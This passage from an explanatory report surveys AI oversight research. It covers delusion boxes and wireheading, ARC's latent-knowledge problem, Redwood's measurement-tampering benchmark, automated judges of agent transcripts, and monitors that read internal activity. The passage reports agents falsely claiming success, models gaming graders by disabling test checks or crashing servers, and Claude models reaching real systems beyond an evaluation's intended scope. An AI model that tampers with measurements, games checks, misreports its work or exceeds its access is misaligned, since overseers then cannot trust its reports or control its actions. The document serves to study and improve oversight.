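The goal-seeking agent may need far less confidence, because each extra step halves the value of reaching its goal. If the real goal takes ten steps and the matching observations take three, the box is worth trying when P exceeds 2^(3 − 10), or about 0.8%.

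The knowledge-seeking agent does not use the delusion box because it can learn nothing from the output of its own program. This is not much help to a developer who wants a diamond guarded or a drawer opened, since the agent has neither goal. Ring and Orseau also argue for most of their results informally, and their agents are idealised planners, whereas a robot can learn to put its hand in front of a camera, a crude form of delusion box, without planning anything.

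### Goals about the world

All three agents that use the box have goals about their inputs. An obvious response is to give an agent a goal about the world itself, called an environmental goal. In an example from *Environmental goals*, on the reference site Arbital, the developers want one apricot on a plate, but the agent receives only a camera's video and a reward signal from an observer with a button.

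One proposal for defining such a goal starts from a state of the world, G, in which there is certainly an apricot on the plate, perhaps because a person has just put it there. The agent summarises any state S as a short list of numbers, φ(S), chosen to be useful for predicting future observations. Its utility is then higher the closer S is to G:

U(S) = −‖φ(S) − φ(G)‖²

A photograph of an apricot in front of the camera may produce the same picture as a real apricot, but the pictures will differ if the camera moves. A summary that is good for prediction should therefore distinguish the two. A delusion box is harder to exclude, because it can make every future observation match what a real apricot would produce, whatever the agent does.

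The proposal's answer is to consider the past as well. Just before the agent enters the box, in state B, it could still look at the plate and find it empty, so φ(B) should be far from φ(G). Suppose that φ can change only slowly. If C is the state just inside the box, the triangle inequality gives

‖φ(C) − φ(G)‖ ≥ ‖φ(B) − φ(G)‖ − ‖φ(C) − φ(B)‖

If B is 10 units from G and φ can move by at most 1 unit per step, C is at least 9 units from G and has a low utility. But the guaranteed distance shrinks by another unit with each step and reaches zero after ten steps inside the box, so a limit on speed alone does not solve the problem.

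*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* also defines utility over the agent's model of its environment and calls this the natural way to avoid wireheading, in which an agent stimulates its own reward signal instead of earning it. The approach needs an accurate model, though the paper points out that inaccurate models cause much simpler failures anyway, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. Even with an accurate model, developers still have to find the apricot in it, and a trained network's model of the world consists of unlabeled numbers.

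### The diamond vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), turned this difficulty into a specific problem. In its example, an AI protects a diamond by operating a building full of sensors and machinery. Part of the AI, called the predictor, uses the video from a camera so far and a possible series of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People judge some of these predicted videos, and another model learns to imitate their judgements. The AI then searches for actions whose predicted video this model rates highly.

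Some of those actions will be too complicated for people to follow. Such an action might keep the diamond safe, swap it for a fake, or tamper with the camera, and the video could look the same in each case.

The predictor may contain the missing information. If it correctly predicts that the camera will still show a diamond after someone tampers with the camera, the tampering must have affected the predictor's calculations somewhere. Christiano and colleagues call such information latent knowledge. CLIP is a modest real example, since its embeddings held more information about whether an object was real than ordinary caption matching used.

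To get at this information, developers could train a reporter, a network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They can train it only on cases where people are sure of the answer. The hope is that it will also answer correctly in harder cases. But at least two very different reporters would do equally well in training:

direct translator: answer = T(z)

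human simulator: answer = H(v, a)

Here z is the predictor's internal state, v is the video and a is the series of actions. The direct translator converts the predictor's information into human terms. For example, the predictor might represent what is at every point in space, while a person thinks only of "in the vault" or "in the robber's pack". The direct translator would find the point where the diamond is and choose the matching description. The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video.

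| What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | Diamond | There | There |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | Gone | Gone |
| A thief takes it and the camera shows a false picture | Diamond | Gone | There |

The training data contain cases like the first two rows, and perhaps some tampering clumsy enough for people to notice. The reporters give the same answers in all of these cases, so their losses are equal and training doesn't favour the honest one. If the labellers make a mistake, training will favour the human simulator, because it copies the mistake.

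More cameras would make tampering harder, and Christiano and colleagues think it is sensible to set up many independent sensors. But they are not satisfied with this approach, because a sufficiently capable AI might defeat all the sensors, and they would rather not depend on an arms race against an AI that is searching for ways to fool them.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" tests training methods through a kind of game. A builder proposes a method, and a breaker looks for a situation in which it would produce a dishonest reporter. The situation can be simplified or improbable, but not impossible. ISO/IEC's worst-case error rate for spoof detectors is based on similar reasoning, but it is the worst result from a list of tested attacks, whereas the breaker may use anything conceivable.

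### Two remedies and their counterexamples

One reader of the report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (ELK) proposed a held-out sensor, a second sensor in the vault whose readings the developers keep out of the AI's training data. If the AI has learned only to make the first camera's picture look good, the second sensor should reveal the empty pedestal. The developers could use it to check whether a training method has worked, or show its readings to the people who label the reporter's training data.

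ARC's counterexample is a better human simulator. The AI may notice the extra sensor or infer its presence from the developers' past behaviour. The reporter could then predict every sensor's readings and answer as a person who saw them all would. If it is unsure which sensors exist, it can include the likely ones.

The proposal's author had anticipated part of this and compared the danger to reusing a test set. Every time developers look at the hidden sensor and adjust their method, they select for methods that satisfy it. The author also replied that a policy trained entirely on data from before the sensor was installed is unlikely to account for that specific sensor. This seems right for a narrow system in a vault, but less so for a model that has read about security cameras and hidden checks. ARC claimed only that the failure was possible, not likely, so a held-out sensor could still be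 well worth having.

A second remedy is to require the reporter to be continuous, meaning that its answers should change only a little when the world changes only a little. Sam Marks won a prize for this proposal in a competition that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) held in early 2022, which drew 197 proposals. According to ARC's *ELK prize results*, it awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. To win, a proposal had to survive every counterexample that ARC had already published.

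Suppose a robber raises a screen in front of the camera that shows a film of the room with the diamond in it. Raising the screen takes one second on the first attempt, and half as long on each later attempt as on the one before. On the tenth attempt it takes about two milliseconds and fits between two frames of the video. The ninth and tenth attempts are almost the same event, and the direct translator reports a theft in both. The human simulator reports a theft in the first nine attempts but says the diamond is safe in the tenth. Training could therefore penalise a reporter whose answers change sharply between cases where the predictor's internal states are similar.

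The Alignment Research Center's counterexample is a predictor that stores its information as sentences. Adding the word "not" to a sentence barely changes the predictor's internal state but reverses the sentence's meaning. An honest reporter's answer would then have to change abruptly, so the penalty could favour the human simulator. Similar internal states reliably indicate similar situations in the world only if the predictor happens to represent the world that way.

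### A benchmark for measurement tampering

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied a narrower version of the problem in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023). In measurement tampering, an agent makes several measurements of an outcome look good without bringing about the outcome. The researchers built four sets of text examples, each with a true outcome y and several yes-or-no measurements m1, m2 and so on.

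| Dataset | True outcome | Measurements | AUROC for predicting a measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A diamond is still in the vault after a short program has run | Three properties of the vault's contents | 0.97 |
| Generated stories | The AI in a story has met its profit target | Three checks by an auditor | 0.92 |
| Text properties | A text meets a certain condition | Three features of a rewritten version | 0.84 |
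| Function correctness | A program is correct | Five to ten test results | 0.77 |

The last column shows how well a language model could predict individual measurements after training. This matters because the methods try to extract the true outcome from a model that already predicts the measurements, much as ELK's reporter draws on the predictor. In the last two datasets, the model had less information for them to extract.

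Each dataset has a trusted set of simple examples in which every measurement matches the outcome. The other examples are untrusted, and the detector trains on their measurements but not their outcomes. An untrusted example whose measurements are all positive can be a real positive (y = 1) or a fake positive (y = 0). For instance, one program is supposed to add two numbers but only doubles the first. It passes both of its tests, 1 + 1 and 2 + 2, so it is a fake positive. In the diamond dataset, 40% of the untrusted training examples were real positives and 10% were fake ones, so an overseer who believed the measurements would be wrong about one positive in five.

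The benchmark scores a detector by its AUROC for telling real positives from fake ones. One baseline trains a model on the trusted set alone and relies on it learning the outcome rather than the measurements. Another trains a model to predict the measurements on all the data and relies on it being less confident about fakes. Roger and colleagues set a ceiling using a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. They trained the probe on the true outcomes, which a real overseer would not have.

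Their most successful technique, probing for evidence of tampering, uses examples in which the measurements disagree. If two sensors report a diamond and a third doesn't, at least one of them is wrong. The researchers trained a probe to separate these examples from the trusted set, then tested whether it also reacted to fake positives, where the measurements all agree. A related technique trains a probe to tell trusted positives from untrusted ones, in the hope that it will flag fakes more strongly than real positives.

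A third technique first removes what the model's internal activity reveals about the measurements. Let n be the direction, scaled to length one, from the average activity for examples with a negative measurement to the average for all-positive ones. For activity z, the technique computes

z′ = z − (z · n) n

and trains a probe on z′ using the trusted set. If z is (3, 4) and n is (1, 0), z′ is (0, 4). The average difference between the two groups is gone, so the probe has to use something else, which might be the outcome itself. A fourth technique, exclusion fine-tuning, retrains the model's overall prediction without the untrusted examples that have a negative measurement.

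| Dataset | Against the baselines | Against the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Four techniques did better | The paper gives conflicting accounts |
| Generated stories | Three probing techniques did better | Well below a nearly perfect ceiling |
| Text properties | Probing for evidence of tampering did notably better | Still clearly below |
| Function correctness | No technique did better | A large gap remained |

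On the stories, some methods trained on the trusted set did worse than random guessing. They scored well below 0.5, which means they usually ranked fake positives above real ones.

Roger and colleagues are inconsistent about the results on the diamonds, writing in one place that no technique came close to the ceiling and in another that four did. Their discussion also says the best results on the stories almost matched the ceiling, which contradicts their account of those results. In a separate summary for other safety researchers, they wrote more cautiously that no technique reliably came close.

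### How much evidence a tamperer leaves

Tampering may be an easier problem than latent knowledge in general, partly because attempts to tamper can fail and leave evidence. An agent that tries to fake three measurements and manages only two leaves a contradiction, while an agent that does the job honestly has no such failures. The chance of a contradiction depends on the agent's skill, which can be modeled roughly as the probability q that it succeeds in faking any one measurement. If the three attempts are independent, the agent fakes all three measurements with probability q³ and leaves a contradiction with probability 1 − q³ − (1 − q)³.

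| Chance of faking each measurement | All three faked | Contradiction left behind |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 75% |
| 90% | 72.9% | 27% |
| 99% | 97% | 3% |

The untrusted diamond data had three contradictory examples for every two fake positives. In this simple model, that ratio corresponds to an agent that fakes each measurement about 73% of the time. A more skilful agent would leave far fewer contradictory examples for a detector to learn from, and training would push the agent towards greater skill if contradictions reduced its reward. The Redwood researchers recognised this and suggested that developers might have to generate examples of failed tampering separately.

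The techniques did worse on the text-property and function datasets, possibly because these datasets contain no strong evidence from failed attempts. Roger and colleagues were not sure whether the datasets or the techniques were responsible.

They also tested the detectors only on fixed examples, with no agent trying to evade them. A tampering detector that helps set an agent's reward becomes part of the reward sensor, and training can reinforce whatever the detector misses, as it did with robots and visual reward models. The researchers expected their simple techniques to fail seriously in some central cases of tampering. They judged the best one likely to be useful in practice but not robust, and they described their view that tampering might be the easier problem as quite speculative.

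Few researchers took up the benchmark at first. One who had used it was disappointed to find later that it had only two citations. Better presentation might have helped, since some of the tasks are very convoluted. The same researcher doubted that anyone could build robust, redundant measurements for most of the important work people want from AI. A power company can measure electricity in several ways, but it is much less clear how a laboratory would measure whether an AI's safety research was any good. Redwood's researchers acknowledged that tampering detection would not help with that.

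### The worst case and the likely case

ARC's vault inspired Redwood's benchmark, and ARC's Paul Christiano helped to devise two of its techniques, but the two groups disagreed about what counts as progress. ARC wanted a method that no counterexample defeats, because nobody knows how future models will represent the world. Redwood's researchers thought that tampering was the most important and tractable part of the problem, and they accepted methods that work on average, provided that developers can notice the remaining failures and train them away.

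That condition depends on the consequences of a failure. If an AI runs a power plant and occasionally fakes a meter reading, the operator can discover the shortfall later and correct the training. A rare failure that disables the operator's control can't be corrected afterwards, and an average score gives little information about that risk. ARC's standard is more appropriate there, but it counts a method as broken whether it fails in one contrived case or almost everywhere, and a developer choosing between two such methods needs to know which is which. The benchmark can measure that difference, though only for the kinds of tampering in its data.

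In 2021 Christiano and colleagues hoped to make significant progress within a year towards a solution, or at least towards a clear idea of why the problem was hard. The AI company Anthropic has since begun to use a tool meant to read a model's internal activity, but without the guarantee that a solution would provide.

### Reading internal activity as text

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model to work as a pair. The first turns a piece of the original model's internal activity, h, into a written description. The second has only the description and tries to reconstruct the activity:

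h → description → h′

Training rewards the pair when h′ is close to h, so it doesn't require data in which people know what the activity means.

Many of the winning ELK proposals rewarded a reporter if its answers helped a second AI, most often to guess the predictor's internal activity. The Alignment Research Center objected that a reporter could hide information in its choice of words or in made-up details, so that the second AI would succeed even though the answers were false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that training a natural language autoencoder doesn't directly reward true descriptions either. As empirical evidence that the descriptions are still useful, they report that the descriptions became more informative during training, and that they checked their main findings with independent methods.

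They used the tool to examine Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. It revealed cases where the model's internal activity indicated that it thought it was being tested, although it had not written this anywhere. In a benchmark where AI agents had to investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with the tool did better than those without it. This is encouraging for the vault problem, because an overseer would want information that a model has but does not state. But a person can easily put into words and check a model's suspicion that it is being tested. In the vault's difficult cases, people cannot tell whether the description is right.

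Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that one focus of Anthropic's interpretability team is now detecting misalignment that models do not put into words. The team considers it increasingly urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect internal activity directly, because models may be doing more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. An overseer who reads only a model's output and written reasoning may therefore miss more than before.

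The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) notes that the limits of many monitoring techniques are still poorly understood. A monitor of a model's internal activity is in some ways a held-out sensor inside the model, and it has the same weakness. If developers train the model until the monitor stops raising alarms, they may have removed the tampering or taught the model to represent it in a way the monitor cannot detect.

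## Overseers that read records instead of watching events

An AI monitor that can't read a software agent's internal activity has to judge the agent by records, usually a transcript of what the agent wrote and did, a screenshot, a test result or the agent's own summary. Each of these depicts an outcome and can look the same whether or not the outcome happened. The agent also helps produce many of these records, whereas Dong Mingzhu had no part in putting her face in front of the camera in Ningbo.

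### Where each record comes from

An overseer can ask what produced a record, whether the agent could have influenced it, and what direct check of the system could replace it.

| Record | Produced by | Agent's influence | Direct check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's summary | The agent | Complete | Query the system for the outcome |
| Reasoning in a transcript | The agent | Complete | Query the system for the outcome |
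| Commands in a transcript | The program that runs the agent | None, unless the agent can edit the log | Compare with the logs of the system that received the commands |
| Screenshot | The operating system or browser | Partial, since the agent chooses what is open | Read the file or database entry behind the screen |
| Test result | A test program | Partial, since the agent wrote the code and may be able to edit the tests | Run a clean copy of the tests on another machine |

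The transcript has two rows because it mixes the agent's commentary with a log that the agent may not have been able to change. An overseer that reads it as a single source can easily give both parts the same weight.

How directly an overseer can check an agent's work depends on the task. If the agent was asked to save a file, the overseer can check the file itself on the disk. If it was asked to buy a book, the order in the shop's database is only another record, though harder for the agent to fake than its own summary. If it was asked to summarize a long report, no query can establish whether the summary is fair.

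### A file that is not on the disk

Say an agent has to save a report in a shared folder. It clicks "Save" and writes that it has saved the file. The screenshot is consistent with this, since the editor shows the file's name and no warning about unsaved changes. But when the overseer queries the disk that holds the shared folder, the file isn't there, because the connection had dropped and the editor had kept a local copy.

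The agent was not being dishonest. The screenshot shows what the editor registered, and the agent based its summary on the same screen, so the two records have a single source. Suppose that 2% of saves fail, that the editor looks normal after 90% of the failures and all of the successes, and that the agent repeats whatever the editor shows. When both records indicate success, the chance that the file is missing is

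(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98) ≈ 0.018

The two favourable records lowered the chance of failure only from 2% to 1.8%, and the summary contributed nothing to that reduction. If the query wrongly shows a missing file as present once in 1,000 times, independently of the editor, a favourable result lowers the chance of failure to about one in 54,000.

A file can have the right name and be empty, so the overseer should read it back and compare its contents with the text. A query run on the agent's own computer might return the local copy, and an agent with administrator rights there could change the answer. The overseer also has to check what should have stayed the same, because a query for the new report would not reveal that the agent had overwritten an old one.

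### Automated judges compared with experts

Many developers use a language model to judge agents, because people are slow and expensive. In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) tested how well such judges agree with experts. They collected 1,302 trajectories from four models working on websites. A trajectory is the full sequence of screens, reasoning and actions. Six experts labelled each trajectory as a success or a failure, and the researchers compared these labels with the verdicts of 12 language-model judges.

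Their main measure was precision, the share of the attempts a judge passed that had really succeeded. The most precise judge, based on GPT-4o, scored 69.8%, so about three in ten of the attempts it passed were failures. Its recall, the share of real successes that it passed, was 83.1%. Its precision was 94.6% on WorkArena, a set of basic office tasks, but 63.0% on a version with longer, multi-step tasks.

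The benchmarks' official checks, which are closer to a query of the disk, are small programs that compare the agent's answer or the website's final state with what the task's designers expected. They had better precision, 83.8%, but a recall of only 55.9%. The accuracy of a direct check depends on how completely and correctly its designer listed the acceptable outcomes. One check required the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected an agent that had given the same answer in a full sentence.

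The table shows the resulting success rates on WebArena, one of the five benchmarks.

| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Official checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The judge rated every agent too high, and the checks rated them all too low. Both also ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, unlike the experts. If the judge had overrated all four agents equally, a developer could still have used it to choose among them.

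Lù and colleagues sorted the judge's mistakes into four common types. In two, the judge accepted the agent's account. One agent had to open the product in the second row and second column, opened one in the first row instead, and wrote that it had the right one. A judge without the screenshot accepted this. Another agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim as fact in its reasoning.

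The other two types are plain misreadings. An agent told to buy a box of cereal put it in the cart and stopped. It truthfully reported that it had found the cereal, but the judge wrote that the agent had bought it. In the last example, the travel time the user wanted was on the screen, but the agent reported that the task was impossible, and the judge still passed it.

Giving the judge more evidence about the final state helped little. A judge based on the smaller GPT-4o mini had a precision of 60.7% when it received only the agent's reasoning and actions, and 64.5% when it also received the last screenshot. Adding a text description of the page to the screenshot lowered precision to 62.1%. Only about 7% of the same judge's warnings about side effects were correct.

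### Newer judges

These models are old, and some judges have since done much better. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) compared four judges with the majority verdict of three people on 100 trajectories. The strictest judge, a Claude Sonnet model, passed 32 of the 44 successes and 2 of the 56 failures, a precision of 94%. Another judge passed 18% of the failures.

A precision of 94% is less of an improvement on 70% than it seems, because precision depends on how often agents succeed, just as the share of a spoof detector's alarms that are correct depends on how common attacks are. In the test, 44% of attempts succeeded. If only 10% had, the same judge's precision would have been about 69%. An agent early in its training, or working on very hard tasks, may well succeed that rarely. The test also included only 56 failures, so the true share of failures that the judge passes could be as high as about 12%.

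*iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use a phone on someone's behalf, reports the closest agreement between a judge and human annotators, at 97% of task verdicts over 100 trajectories. People usually agree with each other less often than that. Pairs of annotators gave the same verdict 88.4% of the time in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), and 89.3% of the time in both *AgentRewardBench* and *MM-ToolSandBox*. Agreement was probably higher in *iPrefBench* because its judge works through a list of specific criteria, which leaves less room for disagreement. Only one person labelled each trajectory, though, so the test doesn't show how often two people would have disagreed.

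Its researchers also ran a second judge, Gemini 3.7 Flash, which agreed with the first on 96.4% of verdicts. This is weaker evidence than agreement with people, because two models that read the same record can make the same mistake. Models also don't always agree. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) had GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model independently examine 150 trajectories to find out when a benchmark's verdict was wrong. A recorded failure might be due to the agent, the checker or a broken task. The two models differed on the verdict or the category in 74 cases, and people reviewed all of these.

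Long tasks are harder to judge because whether a step is right depends on what came before it. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) therefore has judges label every step of runs that can last hundreds of steps. For each step, the judges label which part of the task it serves, whether that part is still feasible, and whether the agent made progress.

Judges that look for misconduct seem to err towards suspicion. *ScopeBench* (2026) tests whether agents stay within the limits of an assignment when crossing them would help. Five people labelled 100 trajectories, and the judge caught all 57 that everyone considered violations. But it also flagged 9 of the 26 that most annotators had cleared, although one or two annotators had also objected to eight of those nine. In a second sample, which the researchers did not have while developing the judge, 36 of 50 flags were correct.

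The opposite happened with agents that handle customers' transactions, where *Catching One in Five* (2026) gives its main result in its title. The paper compares an automated judge with human review and separates faults within a single message from faults in what the agent carries over between messages. It also recommends using a judge's known error rates to correct its totals. If the judge flags a share q of conversations, catches a share R of the faulty ones and wrongly flags a share F of the rest, the true share of faulty conversations is

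(q − F) / (R − F)

With q at 5%, R at 20% and F at 1%, about 21% of conversations are faulty, roughly four times as many as the judge flags. This estimate is sensitive to R, and would rise to 44% if R were 10%. The correction also estimates only how many conversations are faulty, without identifying which ones, and it fails if the agent learns which faults the judge misses. All of these studies used fixed trajectories from agents that were not being trained against the judge.

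### Passing a test without the skill

A test score is also a record of an ability, and an agent can sometimes get the score without having the ability. Hamin and Edelman, writing in late 2025 for NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, define evaluation cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how evaluators have implemented it, in a way that undermines the measurement. The definition doesn't mention intent, so evaluators can apply it without deciding what the model was trying to do.

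CAISI searched its old transcripts with an AI tool and found both solution contamination, where the model finds information that gives away the answer, and grader gaming, where it exploits a flaw in the automatic scoring.

| Benchmark | What models did | Kind | Share of logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (security puzzles) | Searched the internet for answers | Contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | Looked up or installed newer versions of the code | Contamination | 0.1% |
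| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks inside the tests | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (known security flaws) | Crashed the server instead of exploiting the flaw | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

The last column counts only runs where cheating produced a successful solution. The figures are lower bounds, because CAISI was itself reading records and its tool may have missed cases. Even a rate of 4.8% can matter, because if a model appeared to solve 20% of tasks and 4.8 percentage points of that came from cheating, nearly a quarter of its apparent successes would be false.

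Directly checking the final state would expose only some of these cases. If a model disabled checks, the software is still broken and would fail a clean copy of the tests. If it instead copied the repair from a newer version, the software may work perfectly. That would probably satisfy a customer, but an evaluator who wanted to know whether the model could write the repair itself would have to read the transcript to see how the model got it.

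Hamin and Edelman suggest that evaluators review transcripts for cheating with the help of AI tools, close loopholes, state clear rules in the instructions, and agree on what agents may use in each benchmark. Stating clear rules probably takes the least work. Without them, evaluators may disagree about whether an internet search is cheating or resourcefulness, and their scores will not be comparable.

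### Using words and mentioning them

The difference between a thing and a depiction of it also exists in text. Someone who writes that bananas have a peel is using the word "bananas", while someone who writes that "bananas" has seven letters is mentioning it. A transcript that contains the words "delete all files" may come from an agent that ran the command, quoted it from a manual or warned against it. The judge that accepted the claim about the search filter made a related mistake, because it treated the agent's statement that it had applied the filter as proof that it had.

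Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) measured this problem in online moderation in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*. They gave models hateful or false statements, along with replies that repeated some of the wording to refute it, and asked whether each text used or mentioned the harmful language.

| Error | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech: mention taken for use | 20.0% | 6.8% |
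| Hate speech: use taken for mention | 4.4% | 20.0% |
| Misinformation: mention taken for use | 23.4% | 8.1% |
| Misinformation: use taken for mention | 3.9% | 49.8% |

GPT-4 had the lower average error on both topics, but it was much more likely to flag a reply for repeating the words the reply was arguing against. When the researchers asked it directly whether texts were hateful or false, it wrongly flagged 8.9% of the replies to hate speech and 10.2% of the replies to misinformation.

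The model wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies it had earlier mistaken for uses, against 4.5% of the others. Gligorić and colleagues take this as a sign that the first mistake causes the second, which is possible, but some replies may be confusing enough to cause both. Prompts that taught the distinction between use and mention reduced the errors, which supports their explanation. The models are several generations old, so the rates are mainly of historical interest, but a monitor that searches for suspicious words still has to make the same distinction.

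### Searching one laboratory's records

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how hard such a search can be. In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security evaluations. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. The mistake was the reverse of a spoof, since real systems passed for simulated ones.

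Anthropic found three of the incidents by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed this set, which contained the fourth incident, only while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed. The scan was bound to flag many harmless transcripts, because a transcript can mention an address that the agent never connected to. The review found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. Finding all four is encouraging but limited evidence. Even if the incidents were independent, the true miss rate could be as high as 53%, at 95% confidence. They were also alike,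 since the same partner had built all four evaluations. Future evaluations can be checked directly, without transcripts, by testing before the agent starts whether the machine can reach the internet.

METR has since given its own view of how reliable Anthropic's oversight is. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* argues that catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developer did not intend) is unlikely, partly because Anthropic uses automated monitoring of how its staff use the models. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than Anthropic believes.

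In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in October that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards or to Anthropic's alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A judgement based on limited capabilities also becomes less reassuring as models become more capable.

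The reviewers also worked from a record, since they relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but Jurkovic and colleagues state that it made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions. They were engaged before Anthropic announced wider access for independent evaluators, and they expect different terms in future.
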